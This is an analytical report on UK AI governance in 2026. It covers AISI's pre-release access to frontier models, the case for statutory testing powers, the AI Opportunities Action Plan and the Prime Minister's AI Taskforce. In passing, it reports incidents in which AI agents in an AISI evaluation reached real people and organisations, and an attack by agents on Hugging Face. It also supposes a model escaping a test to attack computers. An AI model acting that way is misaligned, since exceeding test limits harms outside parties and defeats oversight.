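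The dispute widened on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

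Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request, although the companies and the White House did not, so the request was probably made. The American official called the restriction "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, unless American testers had already finished with that model. The Mythos 5.1 decision may have had the same cause, since Anthropic said that it was coordinating wider access with the American government, but nobody has shown that the White House requested that decision.

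The restriction also conflicted with an earlier agreement. In April 2024, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced that the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them (Donelan, in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). A later American administration nevertheless put its own review first.

Access returned in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, including a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United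 Nations (*Build machines that serve us*, Tribune).

The speech left some doubt about how much access AISI had recovered. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He may well have had their models in mind when he mentioned the latest generation, but he did not say so. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

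Through voluntary cooperation, AISI has tested more than 30 systems, sometimes with safeguards removed, and helped companies fix weaknesses before criminals found them. It might have got less from a hostile company under legal orders. But AISI has no right to test any particular model, cannot control when it gets access, and has no protection if another government objects. For about three weeks in September and October, its access to new models from two of its main partners appears to have depended on a decision in Washington.

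MPs have run into the same limit when asking for documents. METR had reported in October on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Byrne asked the company for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying the redacted parts could help other developers move faster. Byrne replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the material, but that does not explain why a committee could not read it in private.

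### Should AISI have legal powers?

The case for giving AISI a legal right to examine models depends on four claims:

1. Some frontier models could do enough harm that independent experts should examine them before release.
2. Voluntary agreements do not reliably secure that examination.
3. A legal duty would secure it where agreements fail.
4. AISI is the right body to hold the power.

Ministers already accept that independent experts should examine powerful models, since they pay AISI to do it. The government cautions that controlled tests do not measure real-world risk, but this is a weaker objection to testing after the incidents of 2026, when agents' actions in one of AISI's own evaluations reached real people and organisations.

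Opinion is more divided over whether voluntary agreements are enough. Byrne's committee has concluded that they are not. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering legal requirements. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns on AI and copyright, called for mandatory testing after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

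TNW also gave the opposing case that one withheld model does not amount to a policy. This was reasonable on 10 September, but within two weeks the reported White House request had extended to three more models. The restriction then ended in October without any law, which supports the defenders of the present system. However, Narayan concedes much of the critics' point by warning about permanence. A safety check that depends on a minister's good relations with Washington may be missing when relations are bad and the model is dangerous.

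The hardest objection to answer is that a British law might not reach the leading developers, which are American. Preston Byrne, a lawyer unconnected to the committee's dispute with Anthropic, objected to mandatory British testing from the American side. Parliament can make law for companies abroad, but enforcing it is harder. The most practical approach would be to make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine there.

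Such a condition would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer the model to any organisation outside the United States. It could have applied to Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol if their developers wanted British customers for them. The developers would then have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with a White House request, and might have delayed the British release until Washington was satisfied. If Washington used export controls instead of a request, as it did in June, a company could not lawfully send the model to AISI without a licence.

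A delay would at least keep an untested model off the British market, but it would not protect Britain from a model that escapes a test in California and attacks computers elsewhere. Ministers tabled an inspection clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address this problem, though it cannot overrule American law.

Some people would respond to American control by building a British model. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, warned that access to American models might be restricted again and argued for a sovereign alternative. A British model would reduce the country's dependence on foreign companies, but it would not help AISI test the foreign models that people in Britain would still use.

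Even supporters of a legal duty to submit models for testing disagree about whether AISI should enforce it. One worry is that companies would stop trusting it. De Zoete attributes AISI's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers, which is a reason to protect those relationships, though he did not present it as an argument against legislation. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require its engineers to explain candidly how a safeguard works and where they think it is weak, and testers with limited time need that help. However, banks are legally compelled to give their supervisors highly confidential information and still talk to them informally, so compulsion need not end cooperation.

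The other worry is that testing and regulation are different jobs. If AISI could block a release, every finding might start a legal dispute, and companies would have a reason to show AISI as little as possible. AISI's researchers might also find it awkward to admit that a model they had cleared was dangerous. These are arguments for the separate regulator that Byrne's committee wants. But very few people know how to test frontier models, and the regulator would compete with AISI to hire them.

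Parliament could give AISI a right to examine any frontier model offered in Britain and leave decisions about release to a regulator. Aviation has a similar division: the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence from airlines and manufacturers, but the Civil Aviation Authority decides who may fly. This looks better than either the present arrangement or a single body with both powers, because companies could no longer choose which models AISI saw, and its scientists would stay out of most legal disputes. An Act could also require AISI, for example, to report regularly to Parliament and to secure the dangerous models it receives, which would matter more after the incident in its own tests.

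Ministers have not chosen any of these options. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the measures he announced contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

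## Commissioned reviews and personal advisers: the AI Opportunities Action Plan

AISI gives ministers test results and mostly leaves them to draw the conclusions. When ministers want recommendations, they often ask one person, who gives them in a published review or in private.

A commissioned review has a named author, a deadline of a few months and numbered recommendations, and the government normally publishes a reply. Anyone can then compare the proposals with what ministers accepted. A personal adviser talks to the minister in private and publishes nothing, so outsiders can rarely trace a decision to the advice. Freedom of information requests seldom help, because departments can often withhold advice about policies they are still forming.

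Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Keir Starmer's government. On 13 January 2025, the day the plan came out, the government announced that he would also be Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities.

### The AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Until 2023 ministers also had two standing bodies to advise them on AI. One was the AI Council, which Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had proposed in their commissioned review of 2017, as one of 18 recommendations. Its members came from universities, business and the public sector, and its chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur. The council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, made 16 recommendations and called for a national AI strategy, which the government published that September. Ministers wound the council up in 2023, soon after they announced the Foundation Model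 Taskforce.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was a team of civil servants with an independent advisory board. It studied questions that the AI Council mostly did not, such as how algorithms can discriminate in recruitment, lending, policing and local government. In 2020 it recommended requiring public bodies to publish information about algorithms that significantly affect decisions about individuals. Officials then designed a standard form for publishing this information, and in February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments, though by policy rather than by law.

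In 2018 ministers said they would put the centre on a statutory footing, but they never did. They let the board's term run out in September 2023 without appointing a new board. Its civil servants carried on inside DSIT, and the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.

Both bodies were gone before Clifford's review, so it did not directly replace either, but ministers now had no standing committee of outsiders to advise on AI policy as a whole. A standing committee can return to a subject and ask what happened to its earlier advice. But its members have to agree on a text, which tends to weaken it, and ministers can take as long as they like to respond. A single author can take a strong position, and a review attracts enough attention that ministers usually have to answer it, but the author has no continuing duty afterwards to check whether they keep their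 promises.

### How Clifford wrote the plan

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned the plan on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour won the general election. *Putting AI at the heart of government's agenda*, a summary by the trade association techUK, gave September as the date for Clifford's recommendations, but the government published them in January with its reply. Publishing the two together spared ministers months of questions about what they would accept, but outsiders could not comment on the recommendations before the government had decided.

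The government's website labels the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* an "independent report". Its independence was limited, because Kyle's officials helped to prepare it and Kyle wrote the foreword. But the judgements were Clifford's own, and he often wrote in the first person.

Some of the plan's evidence was thin. The claim that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time rests on interviews with business leaders. The estimate that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain.

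Clifford's central argument depended more on comparing two mistakes than on these numbers. If Britain invested in AI and progress slowed, it would still benefit from better computers and a more skilled workforce. If it did not invest and progress continued, other countries would make the important decisions about the technology. He concluded that underinvesting was the greater risk. This is persuasive for training and public computers, which are useful in either case, but less so for his proposal that the state should back particular companies, because the state could lose its money even if AI did well.

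### The 50 recommendations

| Theme | Recommendations | Examples | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1–6 | Expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030; create AI Growth Zones | Agreed to all |
| Data | 7–13 | Open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers | Agreed to six, partly to one |
| Skills and talent | 14–22 | A scholarship on the scale of the Rhodes; headhunt leading researchers | Agreed to eight, partly to one |
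| Regulation, safety and assurance | 23–30 | Grow AISI; fund regulators; reform copyright | Agreed to seven; consultation on copyright |
| AI in public services | 31–42 | Test many tools, then expand the successful ones | Agreed to all |
| Government as a customer | 43–46 | Use purchasing to shape the market | Agreed to all |
| AI in business | 47–49 | Appoint champions for major industries | Agreed to all |
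| British AI companies | 50 | Create a unit called UK Sovereign AI | Agreed |

The first group contained the plan's largest physical projects. AI Growth Zones are areas where data centre developers get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. The AI Research Resource is a set of powerful public computers that universities and small companies can use. Clifford wanted programme directors, modelled on those at DARPA and ARIA, to give large shares of the resource's computing capacity to a few important projects.

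His proposals for public services followed a sequence he called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials would look for problems that AI might solve, test cheap prototypes and fund the national rollout of the best ones. To recruit specialists, departments would pay at least 75% of the private-sector rate.

Recommendation 50, the most interventionist, proposed UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies, enter joint ventures and help firms get computing power, data and foreign staff. In return, Britain would receive a share of the profits and some influence over how the most advanced AI develops. Clifford argued that the market alone would not produce a British challenger to the leading AI companies, and cited Japan's industrial planning in the 1960s as a better guide.

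### What the plan recommended on regulation and AISI

Clifford considered Britain's light approach to regulation a strength and wanted ministers to preserve it. Most of his recommendations on regulation were meant to bring AI products into use faster. Departments would fund regulators to build expertise in AI and tell them to support safe innovation. Regulators would set up more "sandboxes", in which companies can try out a product under supervision before it meets every normal requirement. They would also publish a yearly report on how they had helped AI to grow, including how long they took to decide on licences.

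Clifford suggested that if this did not change regulators' behaviour, a central body could issue trial licences overriding their rules and accept liability for the risks. That would probably need an Act, since ministers cannot on their own excuse a company from a duty that Parliament has imposed.

In recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to keep supporting AISI and expand its research. He added in the explanation that ministers should quickly make clear how they would regulate frontier models, and that any rules should above all protect AISI's expertise and the trust it had built with companies. He did not specify what the rules should require, nor did he ask for AISI to have legal powers.

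The government's reply to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* went further than the plan itself. DSIT would consult on legislation to protect the public from critical risks of the most powerful models, and the government intended to make AISI a statutory body. Kyle had already promised the consultation when he commissioned the plan, telling Parliament in a written statement that it would start "shortly".

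Neither promise had led to an Act by December 2026. Ministers could still claim progress on recommendation 23, because its headline covered only support and growth, which the 2025 Spending Review funded. A statutory footing was in the government's reply but not in the recommendation, so it is easy to overlook in a count of recommendations met.

### What ministers meant by "all 50"

On the day of publication Starmer agreed "to take forward all 50 recommendations", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). In its formal reply, however, the government marked 47 "Agree" and two "Partially agree". The remaining recommendation was to make it at least as easy to train AI on copyrighted work as it is in the EU. The government replied only that it had launched a consultation, and the recommendation later met strong opposition in Parliament.

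Even "Agree" covered different levels of commitment. Clifford had asked for a 10-year investment commitment on computing, but ministers agreed to a 10-year "roadmap". He wanted the government to require all regulators to report on AI every year, but ministers agreed to request reports from regulators with significant AI activities. Six recommendations on data received the same answer, that DSIT would explore how to take them forward while it developed the National Data Library, a planned service for sharing public data.

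Other replies were more definite. Ministers promised to begin work on a new supercomputer and to put the first Growth Zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, if they could find a private partner. Its data centre would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 500. Nearly every reply also had a date, so journalists and MPs could check progress.

Agreeing to the plan meant that ministers accepted its general direction and would be embarrassed if they did nothing, but none of this created a legal duty.

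### Progress since January 2025

In its one-year report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 29 January 2026, the government claimed to have met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. It has not published a full count since. The government assessed its own progress, and did so against its replies to the plan, some of which were weaker than Clifford's proposals.

#### Money

Most of the sums in the progress report were allocations for future years rather than money already spent.

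| Programme | Public money | Stage in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI computing | £2 billion | Isambard-AI in Bristol running; larger machine for Cambridge approved |
| Health Data Research Service | Up to £600 million, shared with the Wellcome charity | Chair and chief executive appointed |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Main phase due to begin in April |
| Technology skills (TechFirst) | £187 million | Recruiting its first scholars |
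| National Data Library | Over £100 million | First call for proposals open |
| Fund for testing and certifying AI | £11 million | First round due in spring |

OpenBind, a project building a dataset for drug discovery, had already received one of the smaller sums, £8 million. By July the sovereign AI fund had also invested in several companies, including Ineffable Intelligence, a new AI developer, and Isomorphic Labs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Isomorphic Labs is based in London but belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which makes it an odd choice if the aim is to create a British rival to the large American companies.

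It is hard to credit the plan with particular results, such as the growth in public computing capacity. An infographic on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* reported that public AI capacity had risen from 2 to 21 exaflops during 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) Most of the increase came from Isambard-AI, which Rishi Sunak's government had commissioned in 2023. Ministers were also partly making up for their own decision in August 2024, a week after they appointed Clifford, to shelve £500 million that Sunak had promised for the same research computers. The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops, and by early 2026 the country had 5% of that.

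#### Sites

By January 2026 the government had designated five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, Lanarkshire, and North and South Wales. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. These figures mainly reflect companies' plans, which can change. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI withdrew from one of the first large projects, a campus with the British firm Nscale, and blamed regulation and energy prices. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, rejected that explanation. An AI unit has little control over electricity prices, so faster planning decisions may not be enough to get the data centres built.

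City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) made a similar complaint at the plan's first anniversary. By then, leading British AI firms had raised more than £20 billion privately, but it was less clear that infrastructure was keeping pace with this investment.

#### Changes, delays and a partial reversal

Some of the most visible results were in public services. By January 2026 AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, though the fund that paid for this predated the plan. About 1,000 officials in 22 councils were using Minute, a tool that writes up meetings.

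Progress on regulation was slower. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) noted that ministers had met only half of the plan's regulatory recommendations. If that means four of the eight, they had met 34 of the other 42, or about 81%. Hersey's *Real progress on regulation is hard to discern* (2026) also found the least progress in this part of the plan. One likely reason is that ministers can allocate money or designate a site themselves, whereas regulators are often independent and changing their rules may require legislation. The government had asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", a sandbox covering the whole economy, but had not yet set one up.

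Ministers did more than expected on the two recommendations they had only partly accepted. Clifford had proposed a single collection of copyright-cleared British media that AI companies could license. The government instead started a marketplace where museums and archives can license their own digitised material, and 12 institutions joined the pilot. He had also wanted easier visas for graduates of leading foreign AI universities. The government first pointed to existing visa routes, but within a year it was expanding the scheme for graduates of top universities.

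Clifford's copyright proposal had become a contested consultation, regulators' annual reports had only just begun to take shape, and the law on frontier AI had not appeared. The rest of the plan depended heavily on DSIT. When DSIT was abolished in July 2026, responsibility for that work was split between the Cabinet Office and other departments.

### Clifford's overlapping positions

Clifford chaired both ARIA and Entrepreneur First when he wrote the plan, according to Whittaker's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*. Entrepreneur First, which he co-founded, invests in people starting technology companies. From January 2025 he also advised Starmer, leading a team drawn from Downing Street and DSIT. These positions raised two concerns.

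The first was financial, because an investor in start-ups could gain from Clifford's recommendations that the state invest in AI start-ups, buy more from them and pay them for the time they spend bidding for contracts. This matters even if he acted in good faith, since a person who has spent years backing founders may sincerely believe that whatever helps founders helps the country. A trade unionist or a hospital manager with the same brief might have written a different plan.

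The second concern was that ARIA is supposed to be independent of ministers, but its chair is badly placed to resist the Prime Minister while working for him. Clifford recommended ARIA as a model for allocating public computing, and the Sovereign AI Unit he proposed then expanded ARIA's fellowship with Pillar VC. That isn't evidence that he arranged the expansion, and he was unlikely to profit personally from a public agency's fellowship, but it shows how closely his roles were connected.

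The declared safeguard against conflicts of interest was a single sentence in the terms of reference for the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, under which officials would "work with Matt Clifford to identify and address" any potential conflicts. The terms did not require him to sell investments, stay out of particular recommendations or publish what the officials decided. This was a weaker public commitment than Ian Hogarth's agreement to sell his AI holdings or the freeze on vaccine trading by one of Kate Bingham's funds.

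The case for Clifford is that his interests were well known and he was chosen for his experience. He described himself to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025 as a start-up investor who had advised two governments on AI. Ministers decided which of his recommendations to accept and published their responses. A reviewer with no ties to the industry might also have known much less about why British AI companies move abroad or fail to grow.

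This justifies asking him to write the review, where readers could judge the result. It is a weaker defence of his second job, because nobody outside government could see what he advised Starmer or whether he stood aside when a subject involved his investments. A published list of such subjects would have dealt with much of this problem while letting the government keep his expertise.

The same difficulty applies to less formal advisers. When the plan came out, the government announced that Sir Demis Hassabis would also "provide expertise". Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests, and Isomorphic Labs, in which the sovereign AI fund later invested. The announcement gave no terms for his role. The public has little way of knowing what part, if any, he played in the policy behind the investment, though this does not suggest that he sought it.

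### The Prime Minister's AI adviser

The title and duties of the Prime Minister's AI adviser have changed with each holder. Henry de Zoete, now one of AISI's directors, did a similar job under Sunak. Clifford's job as adviser on AI opportunities was mostly to carry out his own plan. He left for personal reasons at the end of July 2025, after little more than six months, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

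Jade Leung replaced Clifford on 15 August 2025. She had led governance work at OpenAI before joining AISI, and she stayed on as the institute's chief technology officer. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she reported to both Starmer and the technology secretary and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her brief was broader than Clifford's because it included preparing the country for the effects of "transformative AI" as well as gaining the benefits.

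The arrangement let the Prime Minister ask what the latest models could do and get an answer from someone who had helped to test them, without waiting for a departmental summary. It also gave AISI a voice in Downing Street.

Leung's two roles also had drawbacks. She was advising on economic growth while leading technical work that might show a popular product to be dangerous, and a company unhappy with a test result knew that the same person advised the Prime Minister. She could not easily give Starmer an independent opinion on AISI's budget or on whether it should have statutory powers. The announcement of her appointment addressed the overlap only by saying that she would divide her time between the roles. Her conflict of interest seems less serious than Clifford's because both her employers were public bodies, but it gave Starmer a reason to seek a second opinion on AISI.

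Her influence is hard to measure because the job produces no reports. When she stepped down, Narayan credited her with a British AI deal with Ukraine, the building of AISI and the establishment of Growth Zones. The last claim is only partly right, because Clifford proposed the zones and ministers announced the first one seven months before she became adviser, though she may have helped with the later ones. Praise on someone's departure is weak evidence, but there is little other evidence.

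Leung stayed in post when the Prime Minister changed in July 2026. Burnham's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gave an adviser on AI the role of supporting his new taskforce, separate from Lord Vallance's role as its chair.

On 23 September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course" but did not name one.

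## A unit at the centre of government: the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce of 2026

Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 and announced the same day that he would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for AI policy since 2023. On 24 July he launched the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. The Taskforce is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which he had just created. The Prime Minister's next AI adviser will support the Taskforce.

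### Three departments instead of one

City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that the idea of breaking up DSIT came from inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the discussions, and neither Downing Street nor DSIT would comment. In 2024 Keir Starmer's government had moved the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds online public services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told City AM that civil servants at the centre had resented this, which is a plausible motive. But the Cabinet Office did not get GDS back.

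| New home | Main work received from DSIT | Secretary of state |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office and OPMC | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute (AISI) | Louise Haigh |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) | Science policy, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, the Sovereign AI Fund | Jonathan Reynolds |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | GDS, telecoms, online safety | Lisa Nandy |

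Most of the money probably went to BIST, since DSIT's largest cost was research. Andy Westwood, a former ministerial adviser, said in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) that DSIT had spent £14 billion a year and the old trade department £4 billion.

Burnham moved AI into the centre of government while moving much of the Cabinet Office's other work out. To make the centre smaller, he sent the Cabinet Office's equality office to the housing department, its fraud authority to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and its policy on digital identity to the culture department. He also made an exception for local economic growth, which he moved to a new office called No.10 North. The Stack, a technology news site, remarked that this was a lot of central control for a politician who presents himself as a decentraliser.

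### What the taskforce is for

Ministers set out the taskforce's purpose in the launch announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The taskforce runs the AI strategy and leads AI adoption across the public sector, and broadly aims to improve public services and grow the economy. It is not a regulator and cannot make rules, inspect companies or stop the sale of a product. Ministers did not list AI safety among its purposes. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke at the launch of using AI to "secure our country", but he named growth, public services and opportunity as the taskforce's focus. Jade Leung, AISI's former chief technology officer, became the taskforce's security adviser in the autumn.

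Even the taskforce's work on adoption overlaps with that of other bodies. The government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, gives the Cabinet Office the lead on adoption across the Civil Service, while the launch announcement gives the taskforce the lead across the whole public sector. Those two can probably share the work easily, because OPMC contains the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Dividing the work with GDS is harder, because GDS is still responsible for modernising public services and includes the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for officials. Departments have also needed its approval for large purchases of software and hardware, according to a report in The Register relayed by the Russian trade publication CNews. The taskforce therefore has to get departments to use AI, while the culture department, through GDS, controls some of the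 most useful means of doing so.

The launch announcement contained no budget, staff numbers, targets or end date.

### Who answers to whom

The government gave the taskforce two reporting lines, and put AISI in the same office without placing it under the taskforce:

- **The taskforce** reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan.
- **Lord Vallance**, its chair, reports directly to Burnham.
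- **Narayan** leads the taskforce as a minister. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists him as a Minister of State in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, so he works under Haigh and Reynolds. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member.
- **AISI** answers to ministers in the Cabinet Office.

Vallance reports to the Prime Minister, while the taskforce's officials answer to Narayan. If the two disagreed about a programme, Vallance could take the argument to the Prime Minister, but the officials working on it would still answer to Narayan. Vallance was science minister until Burnham's reshuffle and no longer holds a ministerial post, so Narayan has to answer for the taskforce in the Commons. Vallance also chairs the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a separate development project, and ministers have not said how he will divide his time.

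Narayan's joint post connects two of the departments that inherited DSIT's work. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to him on 4 September about AI safety, she also asked about ARIA, which BIST sponsors. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and Starmer's former AI adviser, had accepted what she called a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep his post at ARIA. In her letter, published by the House of Commons, she called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and whether any conflict would be too serious for Clifford to manage by standing aside from particular decisions. Both subjects would have belonged to one department under the old structure, but they are now linked only through Narayan, who reports to two secretaries of state.

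### When promotion and warning conflict

Because the taskforce promotes the use of AI while AISI looks for problems with it, they are bound to disagree at some point. Suppose the taskforce wants hospitals to adopt an assistant built on a new American model, and AISI finds that a determined user can get round the model's safeguards. AISI can't block the purchase. It would report the finding to ministers, and the minister most directly concerned, Narayan, also leads the taskforce.

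If Narayan decided to wait, Vallance could appeal to Burnham, but if he decided to go ahead, AISI's directors would have no formal right to take the matter further. The taskforce therefore has a direct formal route to the Prime Minister that AISI lacks. AISI's directors did write to Burnham in November, and he asked them to publish the letter. But they had that access because he wanted to hear from them, and a Prime Minister who was less worried about AI might not.

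This problem partly predates the taskforce. At DSIT, Peter Kyle was responsible for both AISI and attracting AI companies, and could settle such a dispute himself without anyone outside the department knowing. The Prime Minister is better placed to judge in one respect, because he can tell the health department what to do, but he has far less time to read test results. Both arrangements are weak in that nobody has to publish the disagreement or explain the decision.

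Vallance might also raise the warning himself. He was Government Chief Scientific Adviser for five years, and nothing in his terms prevents him from telling Burnham that a plan is unsafe. But it would be better not to rely on that, since his successor could care only about growth.

### Little on the public record

By early December 2026 the taskforce appeared to have published no strategy, accounts or recommendations under its own name. Narayan announced the October measures on AI and cybersecurity as a minister. When 10 Downing Street set out Burnham's plans for AI on 30 November, it mentioned AISI several times but did not mention the taskforce.

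One innocent explanation is that the taskforce had to take over work from a department that was closing. Another is that a unit that coordinates other departments may do most of its work in private meetings. But Narayan invited a more demanding comparison when he promised to work with "the urgency and importance of the Vaccines Taskforce" (Markson, 2026, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*). That unit had reached most of its seven outline deals within about four months of Kate Bingham's arrival. The AI Taskforce has existed for slightly longer, but it has no published target, so nobody outside government can tell whether it is late.

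### The Cabinet committee on AI

Burnham announced the new Cabinet committee at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, as if the full Cabinet had made them. The taskforce lacks this authority. If the health secretary refused to adopt an AI tool, the taskforce could only try to persuade her or ask the Prime Minister to step in. A Cabinet committee could make the decision, and she would have to accept it or resign.

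10 Downing Street described the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". Burnham will chair it. The government has not named the other members, but Haigh, Reynolds, Nandy and Narayan are the obvious candidates. Vallance would normally attend only by invitation, because he is not a minister. The government has also not explained how the committee will work with the taskforce. The natural arrangement would be for the taskforce to prepare the committee's papers and carry out its decisions, with AISI supplying evidence.

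The committee also helps in the hospital example. AISI's finding could now go to a meeting where the health secretary hears it alongside the taskforce's case for the purchase, rather than to a minister responsible for both. The public still would not see the argument, because Cabinet committee papers normally stay closed for about 20 years.

The July structure seems to have been designed mainly to promote growth, and safety became prominent later. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.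 By then hackers had attacked the DWP, probably with the help of AI tools. Burnham responded by asking the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, an instruction that is much easier to give from the centre.

### The argument over centralising

The best reason to run AI policy from the Prime Minister's office is its authority over other departments. Almost every department will use AI, and DSIT could advise the others but rarely make them change. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, who opposed breaking up DSIT, accepts that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government. In June, before Burnham took office, Onwurah's committee reached a similar view about digital services. It concluded that the Cabinet Office should have housed the government's digital centre, because every public body now depends on digital technology (Trendall,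 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

A central unit may also be quicker, since disputes between departments go through fewer steps before reaching someone who can settle them. Baroness Anderson, who defended the changes in the House of Lords on 21 July, argued that ministers should not treat science and technology as "an isolated issue" and that the new structure would be more coherent and agile. She did not explain how dividing one department's work among three would make it more coherent.

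Some of the support for Burnham's plan was for a different part of it, the return of science to the business department. Greg Clark and George Freeman, both former Conservative science ministers, welcomed that change. Freeman thought DSIT had paid too much attention to AI and too little to other technologies. Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, thought researchers had grown comfortable making their case to people who already agreed with them. These are respectable arguments for BIST, but they hardly bear on whether the Prime Minister's office should run AI policy.

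Dunlop makes the fullest case against the changes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, with three main points about AI.

The first is the cost of moving. New IT systems, aligning salaries and lost working time can make a large reorganisation cost hundreds of millions of pounds, though nobody appears to have published an estimate for this one. Losing staff may matter more than the money. GDS has now belonged to three departments in three years, and Laura Gilbert, a former head of data science in Downing Street, warned that the best technical people find other jobs quickly when nobody explains what is happening, according to CNews. The specialists who write AI policy could presumably leave just as easily.

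Dunlop's second objection is that AI policy has been separated from related work. DSIT could consider AI together with computing infrastructure, other new technologies and the government's own digital services. Narayan now works in two departments, neither of which contains GDS or the Incubator for AI. Ben Johnson made the same point to Times Higher Education, saying that DSIT had people working on supply chains, research and regulation in one building. He doubted that a single minister could bring them together from outside.

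Her last point is that GDS struggled to transform public services during more than a decade in the Cabinet Office. This is a serious objection to the claim that being at the centre gives a unit authority, but not a decisive one, because GDS did not do noticeably better in DSIT. Gilbert thought the move there had greatly limited what it could do, and Onwurah's committee blamed the 2024 transfer, together with changing priorities, for holding back the government's digital plans. If GDS had trouble in both places, the cause may be something else, such as weak control over departmental budgets or old computer systems, and moving AI policy to the centre would not fix either.

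The same evidence suggests that frequent moves do harm wherever a unit ends up. Onwurah's committee thought the Cabinet Office was the right home for digital government but still advised against moving it back during this parliament. Burnham moved GDS again anyway, and sent it to the culture department rather than the Cabinet Office.

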